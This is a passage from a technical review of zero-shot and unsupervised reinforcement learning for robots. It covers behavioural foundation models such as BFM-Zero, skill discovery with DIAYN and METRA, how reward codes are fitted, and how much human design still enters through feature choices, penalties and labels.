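Going from the privileged model to the deployable one made motion tracking 2.5% worse and poses 11% worse, but reduced the reward by 26%. Both the policy's information and the physics changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why rewards suffered most. Many of the test rewards are sparse, so a slightly wrong movement earns much less. The code for a reward also depends on which stored states the program samples. When they repeated the calculation for a reward for standing still, a few of the resulting policies did very badly.

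Other tests also suggest that the way the code is calculated limits performance. The average reward was 307 with codes of 512 numbers, compared with 273 for the usual 256, but it fell to 252 with 1,024. (These scores used states from the recordings to calculate the code, so they aren't comparable with the table.) The researchers then searched for better codes on selected tasks by trying them in simulation. With this search, the model with 1,024 numbers matched or beat smaller ones, so it had learned good policies that the averaging formula failed to select.

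Stored states from the motion recordings gave better codes for ordinary walking, while those from the robot's own practice gave better codes for turning and crouching.

### Trials on the robot

A single model controlled the real G1 in all the zero-shot trials. The robot followed dances, fighting moves and several styles of walking, and moved smoothly between target poses, even when one of them was physically impossible. It also performed tasks specified by rewards for speed, pelvis height and wrist height. Because the code for a reward is an average, the code for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their codes. Combining codes this way let the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. After Li and colleagues pulled it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its pose.

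These reward trials are demonstrations on selected tasks, but Li and colleagues also measured tracking error for six motions. The error averaged 1.14 on the robot and 0.80 in simulation with varied physics, so it was about 40% larger on the robot. They describe the gap as only 0.0117 radians per joint, apparently by dividing the difference by the number of joints, 29. But the error is the square root of a sum of squares over the joints, so dividing by √29 gives a better estimate of the typical gap, about 0.06 radians or 3.6 degrees. The robot still followed the motions, but the transfer was less exact than the published figure implies.

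When the computed code isn't good enough, a search can improve it without changing the networks. Standing on one leg with an extra 4 kg on its torso, the robot lost its balance within five seconds. The researchers searched in simulation for a code that scored better on a reward for keeping the right foot raised, and with that code the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

### Fitting the wrong reward

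The averaging formula is a form of least squares. It gives the code z that minimises the average squared error of the fitted reward, φ(s) · z, where φ is B after rescaling. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that a small average error isn't enough, because the fitted reward can still rank states in the wrong order.

Choosing a code by least squares can produce a policy that avoids the goal. As an extreme case with a single feature φ, suppose 99 ordinary states have φ = 1 and a reward of 0.3, and the goal has φ = 0.5 and a reward of 1. The least-squares code is about 0.30, so the fitted reward is 0.30 in the ordinary states and 0.15 at the goal, and an optimal policy for that reward avoids the goal. A code of −1 fits far worse, giving −1 in the ordinary states and −0.5 at the goal, but the agent would go to the goal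 because the fitted reward is highest there.

Tu and colleagues prove that the loss of return is at most the largest error in the fitted reward multiplied by the total difference in visits between the resulting policy and the best one. An error in the reward is therefore harmless if it leaves the behaviour unchanged. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares code and adjusts it to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states, with a penalty for moving too far from the original fit. It improved performance on 18 of 20 dense-reward tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite and 42 of 45 tasks on a simulated humanoid. With forward-backward representations, BLS raised the success rate from 77.5% to 88.8% in one maze but lowered it from 51.5% to 45.7% in another. Someone also has to choose the threshold between high and low rewards and the weight of the penalty.

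The computed code can also lead the robot into situations that are rare in the training data, where the networks' predictions are unreliable. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) address this in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, using F and B to detect such situations. Averaging F over starting states and multiplying by B(s) and 1 − γ gives the ratio of how often the policy visits s to how often s appears in the data. Without collecting further experience, they search for a code whose estimated return is high after subtracting a χ² penalty on this ratio, much like the penalty Laidlaw and colleagues use against reward hacking.

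### When the data don't cover the task

Choosing a code can only select behaviour the model has already learned. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward representations overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data. As the dataset became smaller or less varied, the predicted returns rose while the actual returns stayed low. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward action from a maze dataset. The standard method then failed to reach either of two goals, although the remaining data contained enough information to reach both. A version that lowers the predicted value of unseen actions reached both goals.

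After 250,000 learning steps, models pretrained on a small, poor dataset and then fine-tuned on a better one did no better than models trained from scratch.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, question whether the features need such complicated training. Learning B together with F means predicting where policies would lead, including policies that take actions missing from the data. Their method, RLDP, trains the features separately by predicting the features of the next few states from the current state and the recorded actions. On its own, this objective tends to give all states similar features, since identical features are easy to predict. RLDP therefore adds a penalty that keeps the features different. It then freezes the features and learns the forward network and the policy much as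 before.

The table gives zero-shot scores out of 1,000, averaged over four tasks for each body. All the methods learned from data an agent had collected using random network distillation.

| Body | Untrained features | Forward-backward | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 613 |
| Point in a maze | 183 | 610 | 671 |

RLDP did better on three of the four bodies, but the results varied a lot between the four training runs. Its advantage is clearer with narrow datasets, where it beat all the other methods on five of six tasks. Features learned by simple prediction are therefore a serious alternative, although they can miss something important, as the walker's flip shows (493 compared with 977).

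Changes in the environment can reduce performance even with plenty of data. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built on BFM-Zero and trained a simulated G1 under varying wind and gravity. In conditions like those in training, its tracking error was 132.7, compared with 117.2 for a model trained without the variation. The policy couldn't identify the current conditions, so it learned a compromise between them. Adding a network that infers the conditions from recent experience reduced the error to 121.5. The full method, MetaBFM, also trains on task rewards where some are available, and uses the reward-free part for other tasks.

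### Writing the reward afterwards

In zero-shot learning, someone still has to write a task reward unless the user supplies a pose or a motion. They write it after training instead of before, so several of the faults of hand-written rewards can return.

One difficulty is choosing the weights. In the code for reaching a goal while avoiding a forbidden place, λ is the weight on avoidance. Suppose the goal gives 1 per step once the robot is there, with γ = 0.9. The direct route takes 10 steps and crosses the forbidden place at step 5, while a detour around it takes 20. Arriving after 10 steps gives a return of 3.49, from which crossing subtracts 0.59λ, and arriving after 20 gives 1.22. The robot therefore crosses whenever λ is below about 3.8, even if its owner considers the place strictly off limits. In practice λ is even harder to choose, because it also has to correct for how common each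 place is in the data.

A reward can also leave out terms. BFM-Zero's reward for standing specifies a pelvis above 60 cm and no movement, but has no terms for the arms or legs. On the real robot, a single reward for raising the arms produced several different behaviours, depending on the sample of stored states. They looked natural because the model had learned from human movement, not because of the reward. A designer can also still rate states one by one, the mistake most participants made in Booth and colleagues' study. A more accurate model would then produce behaviour that fits the mistaken reward more closely.

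Sparse rewards cause less trouble because the agent no longer has to succeed by accident before it can learn. The designer therefore has less reason to add the kind of bonus that made the bicycle go in circles. A similar problem remains if none of the 400,000 stored states counts as a success, because every reward in the average is then zero, and so is the code.

Trial and error also takes much less computation, because the designer can test a revised reward by computing a new average and running a few episodes instead of training again. However, the designer still has to notice when the behaviour is wrong.

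Some aims can't be expressed as this kind of reward. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with one state and two actions that should use both equally often. Whatever reward each action earns, always taking one of them earns at least as much as mixing the two, so the standard method may never produce the even mixture. The paper's version adds an entropy bonus during training, which keeps random policies in the set, and then searches the codes for the policy that best meets the aim. The aim can be any differentiable function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, but a person has to write that function.

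## How much human design remains in methods without a task reward?

In zero-shot learning, a person writes the task reward after training, but people also make choices before and during training that determine what the agent can learn. An agent that learns varied behaviours needs a rule for measuring how different two behaviours are. A robot can change its position, its posture, the angle of one ankle or the effort of one motor. If all these differences count equally, the agent tends to produce whichever is easiest. Designers therefore limit which differences count, and can do so in at least four places.

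| Where the choice enters | Example | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Variables the method compares | Novelty search describes a maze robot by where it finishes | Going to different places |
| Measure of distance | METRA counts steps | Going wherever takes longest to reach |
| Training data | BFM-Zero uses recordings of people | Moving like a person |
| Rule for ending an episode | Hopper's episode ends when it falls | Keeping its balance |

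### A hint for Ant

In the task where Ant had to visit the corners of a square, its observation had 111 numbers. Eysenbach and colleagues trained one set of DIAYN skills with a discriminator that received only the robot's centre of mass. A controller that chose a skill every 100 steps did better on the route with these skills than with ordinary DIAYN skills. Restricting the discriminator's input doesn't specify the corners or their order, but it rewards skills for moving the robot to different places rather than for waving its legs differently, and moving to different places is much of what the task requires. They call this restriction a way to add supervision, and they used it in no other experiment.

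Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021), in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, object that choosing the variables by hand contradicts the aim of reducing manual design. Without such a choice, however, many of the skills they trained with DIAYN on HalfCheetah were frozen poses with a slight shake, which the discriminator could tell apart with over 90% accuracy. They instead learn what matters from an expert. They train a classifier to distinguish the expert's states from a random agent's, using only three or five numbers calculated from the observation, and then give the skill discriminator those numbers instead of the full observation.

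With five learned numbers, HalfCheetah's best forward skill covered 121 units on average, compared with 77 for ordinary DIAYN, and its best backward skill covered 129, compared with 10. With three learned numbers, Hopper's best skill covered 10.1 units, compared with 3.7. Ant's skills still went almost nowhere. The numbers learned for Ant reflected the speeds of its eight joints as well as its speed across the floor, and moving one joint is much easier than walking.

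Klemsdal and colleagues trained the expert policies in these tests on each environment's hand-written reward. A recording of another expert would also work, but in this experiment they avoided choosing variables by relying on a reward someone had already designed.

### Can one choice serve many tasks?

Choosing variables is still much less work than writing a reward for every task. After choosing the robot's position as the variable, a designer can use the resulting skills to send the robot anywhere without deciding how to trade speed against effort for each destination.

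Temporal distance requires even less human design. The robot's body and surroundings determine it, so nobody has to decide how to weigh metres against joint angles. METRA used temporal distance for every body it was tested on.

This reply is convincing for robots that need to move from place to place, but the number of steps between two states doesn't always match how much the difference matters. A robot can fall in a fraction of a second, so temporal distance puts standing and lying on the floor close together. A waiter robot might need to distinguish a level tray from a slightly tilted one, even though it can tilt the tray in a single step.

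A designer who uses temporal distance still has to decide what the robot observes. METRA gives no net reward for a stride if the robot senses only its own body. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* reports that when the robot's position in the room or a clock is added to fix this, the added variables dominate what METRA's network represents, and the agent concentrates on them instead of learning meaningful movements.

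### Twenty hours with a real robot

Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, ran DADS on physical robots without pretraining in simulation. They first changed DADS to reuse stored experience, which made it up to four times as efficient in simulation. They then put two D'Kitty robots, small quadrupeds with 12 joints, in a 4 m by 4 m walled area where five cameras tracked them. Training took 20 hours over three days and about 300,000 steps, which at ten steps a second is a little over eight hours of movement.

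Two design choices guided the robot towards walking, although nobody wrote a reward for it. The network that predicts each skill's effect used only the robot's position on the floor, so skills had to differ in where they took the robot. Episodes also ended when the robot tilted by more than about 25 degrees. Within the first hour it learned to stay upright, which prolonged its episodes. After five or six hours it had a regular gait, and after 16 it could reliably move in several directions.

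People also did a lot of physical work. They stood fallen robots back up because a scripted routine for this was slow and sometimes failed. They tightened screws, replaced motors and limited the motors' power to prevent more damage. Partway through, they switched to using one robot to avoid collisions. They later enlarged the area and, when the larger area was still too small, shortened the episodes from 200 steps to 60.

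In 20 trials of randomly chosen skills, the robot travelled 2.17 m on average in 10 seconds and fell once, though 20 trials are too few to establish how often it falls. A planner could also combine the skills so that the robot walked to a marked goal without further training. The robot had learned more than one gait, even though neither design choice describes one.

### A hundred skills for a quadruped

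In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much the choice of variables matters. They trained 100 skills in simulation for the Unitree A1, another quadruped with 12 joints, using a pseudo-reward like DIAYN's. They measured coverage by dividing the range of each speed, turning rate and tilt reading into 50 intervals, then averaging the share of intervals the skills reached.

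| What the discriminator receives | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Speed and turning rate | 42.9% |
| Speed, turning rate and tilt | 49.6% |
| All of these, plus joint angles and joint speeds | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators: one for speed and turning rate, one for tilt, one for the joints | 58.7% |

The three discriminators receive the same information as the single one in the row above, but coverage is more than twice as high. The pseudo-reward averages their results, so a skill has to be recognisable in each respect to earn the full reward. With 100 skills, a single discriminator gives a reward of up to ln 100, or about 4.6, per step for an unusual pose. If only the joint discriminator recognises the pose and the other two are at chance, the average is 4.6 / 3, or about 1.5, so the agent has much more to gain from moving.

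The 18.3% improvement the paper reports over the best single discriminator is relative; the difference is 9.1 percentage points. The measure leaves out the joints, which puts the discriminator with the full observation at a disadvantage. Even so, in most of the skills learned with that discriminator, the robot did stand still in different poses. Cui and colleagues also ran the skills on the real A1 but give no measurements from it.

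A person chose to divide the readings into these three groups, and this division gives speed, tilt and joint movement equal weight. Cui and colleagues say that future work should aim to rely less on expert knowledge.

### Twenty recordings for a humanoid

A more complex body has many more ways to move, and few of them are useful. The simulated humanoid in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (RGSD) has 69 action dimensions and 359 observation dimensions. The skills METRA learned for it were random movements of the arms, legs and head.

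RGSD therefore starts from 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. A network first learns to turn every pose in a recording into the same direction, with a different direction for each recording. These directions then serve as skill codes. Apart from a constant, DIAYN's pseudo-reward becomes

κ × (direction of the current pose) · z

where κ is a fixed number. When z is the direction of a recording, the agent earns most by reproducing its poses. When z points elsewhere, the agent has to find a movement of its own. It practises both kinds of code in parallel, starts each episode in a pose from the recordings, and has to start again if it falls.

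RGSD reproduced the recordings with an average error of 6.7 to 7.7 cm per body part, depending on the type of movement. Its error for running was 7.7 cm, compared with 15.0 to 16.4 cm for three imitation-based methods. One of these, Meta-Motivo, produced more natural movement than RGSD on most types. The statistical distance between the learned and recorded running was 4.9 for Meta-Motivo, 9.4 for RGSD, 132 for DIAYN and 140 for METRA. This comparison is unfair to DIAYN and METRA, which had no recordings to learn from, but their videos also show little usable movement.

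The recordings showed sidestepping only to the right and without turning, but the humanoid also learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts. In a later task, it had to reach goals in a 20 m by 20 m arena while moving in a requested style. Of the methods tested, only RGSD consistently kept to the style. When the goal was in front and the requested style was moving backwards, the humanoid took a long detour to arrive backwards. The researchers wrote a reward for this task with one term for distance and one for style, and had to choose a constant for each.

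Motion recordings replace the posture and gait terms in a hand-written reward. Choosing 20 clips is easier than tuning 20 weights if someone has recorded the right movements on a similar body.

### Skills nobody would want

An agent trained without a task reward can still exploit a misspecified pseudo-reward. Cui and colleagues wanted varied locomotion, but when their discriminator received the full observation, it gave rapidly rising rewards for static poses, which they call reward hacking.

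A diversity objective also does not penalise damage or harm. DIAYN's skills for HalfCheetah included falling over, and the objective rewarded a fall as much as a run if the discriminator could recognise it as easily. A household robot trained this way could earn a high reward for one of its skills by always breaking the same vase, because that would make the skill very easy to recognise.

METRA rewards distance, which a robot can cover by rolling. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) measured how often robots trained with METRA roll or flip over. HalfCheetah rolled over more than half the time when it received joint readings, and a similar robot flipped in more than 70% of episodes when it received images.

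Yang and colleagues' remedy multiplies METRA's pseudo-reward by a score of 1 in acceptable states and 0 in others. For images, a person writes two short descriptions, such as "agent stands normally" and "agent flips over", and a vision-language model decides which fits the image better. With this score, the robot flipped less than with any other method that also learned to travel. For joint readings, a language model writes the rule as code, such as a rule that the robot has flipped if its body tilts by more than 90 degrees.

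A hand-written score that subtracted a measure of flipping from a measure of running worked poorly. But when the aim was to keep the robot out of a forbidden area, a hand-written score worked best, since it only had to check the robot's position. So some harms are easy to specify by hand, and a language model is more useful for the rest.

### Asking people during training

*COLLIE* builds on METRA and uses labels that rate short segments of behaviour, usually 20 steps long, as good, neutral or bad. For most tasks it uses 40 labels, which cover 800 steps, the length of four of METRA's Ant episodes. It selects the segments that differ most from those already labelled.

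The program extends these labels to new states without training another network. It measures the distance in METRA's φ from the current state to the nearest states labelled good, neutral and bad, and turns the three distances into a weight between 0 and 2. If those distances are 1, 3 and 4, the weight is about 1.8. If the bad state is at distance 1 and the good one at 4, the weight is about 0.2, so the same movement receives a ninth of the reward. The table gives the number of safe squares (or stretches of track) the robot visited, minus the number of unsafe ones.

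| Task | METRA | COLLIE | COLLIE with a hand-written weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay in the north | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, stay within a set range | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid hazardous areas | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| HalfCheetah, don't flip | 187 | 216 | 210 |

The labels help most when much of the space is forbidden. When the hazards are small, METRA loses little by crossing them, and COLLIE does no better than METRA. Fewer labels also make the outcome less reliable. With ten labels, the score for staying in the north averaged 801, with a standard deviation of 654 between runs.

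In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) ask people to name the type of behaviour in a clip, such as running or jumping, or to mark it as irrelevant. They argue that naming is more efficient than comparing two clips when there are many types. If half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are divided equally among four types, a label identifies a relevant behaviour half the time. A comparison helps with one chosen type only if the first clip shows that type and the second doesn't, which by their formula happens 11% of the time with four types and 3% with 16.

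SRSD divides the skill codes equally among the named types and rewards each skill for resembling its assigned type. With 1,400 labels, it generally did better on later tasks than methods without feedback. Even with 40 labels, its skills before any fine-tuning were better than those of ComSD, the unguided method it builds on.

However, the relevant types in the main tests were the later tasks, and a program produced the labels from those tasks' hand-written rewards. SRSD therefore trained with information about the test that the unguided methods lacked. The result shows that labels can convey what a task reward contains, which is useful if nobody has written the reward but people can give the labels.

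COLLIE's labels also came from hard-coded rules, so neither set of main results uses labels from real people. In a separate test, Hussonnois and colleagues labeled 400 segments of a point moving around a circular room, which took them about 20 minutes, or three seconds per label. They disagreed with the simulated labels 30% of the time, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside a target area. The skills learned from their labels looked much like those learned from simulated labels. But each segment was a single picture of a path, and judging whether a humanoid is moving safely would take longer.

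### The return of weights and penalties

Guidance of this kind can bring back faults from hand-written rewards. METRA's pseudo-reward cancels out when a robot goes out and comes back, as potential-based shaping does, but multiplying it by a state-dependent weight breaks this property. Suppose the skill is to go east in a walled room 20 steps wide, with a forbidden strip along one side where the weight is zero. The robot can earn 20 by crossing the permitted part, return west through the strip without losing any reward, and repeat. In 200 steps this earns almost 100, while going east and stopping at the wall earns 20. The best policy therefore goes in circles, like the bicycle, and spends nearly half its time in the forbidden strip. In open space, going due east is better than looping because it earns 200 in 200 steps.

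A penalty would discourage the agent from entering the strip, but someone has to choose its size. Cui and colleagues subtract six penalties from their pseudo-reward, with weights from 2 for vertical speed to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. With 100 skills, the pseudo-reward is at most 4.6 per step. The penalty for leaving the ground at 1.5 m/s, enough for a jump of about 11 cm, is 2 × 1.5² = 4.5. That penalty alone discourages a robot from learning to jump, though jumping would be a very distinctive skill.

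Other penalties may be too weak. The penalty for a collision between parts of the body or with an obstacle is 1. A skill that the discriminators recognise with certainty because of a collision therefore gets a reward of 4.6 − 1 = 3.6, while a smooth skill that they recognise with a probability of 0.3 gets ln 30, or 3.4. Raising every weight isn't a good solution, because a robot can avoid nearly all the penalties and still be recognised by standing still in an unusual pose. The maximum reward before penalties also falls to 3.9 with 50 skills and is 1 per step in METRA, so weights tuned for one method may not suit another.

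Designers still have fewer terms to tune than before. Six penalties serve a hundred skills, whereas the walking rewards for real robots described earlier had 14 or 21 terms for a single policy, including some for speed and heading that a diversity method doesn't need. But designers can't easily drop the remaining penalties. BFM-Zero's real robot, for example, was unstable without its penalties.

A designer can end the episode when something goes wrong instead of choosing a weight, but this works only if the agent gains from longer episodes. Eysenbach and colleagues note that finishing early is desirable in some tasks, such as driving a car out of a valley, and for those tasks they suggest removing the constant that rewards DIAYN for continuing. The designer therefore has to know whether finishing early is desirable. Ending episodes this way can also keep the agent from learning useful skills.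 The D'Kitty robot's episodes ended whenever it tipped over, so it never practised getting up, and a person had to set it upright.
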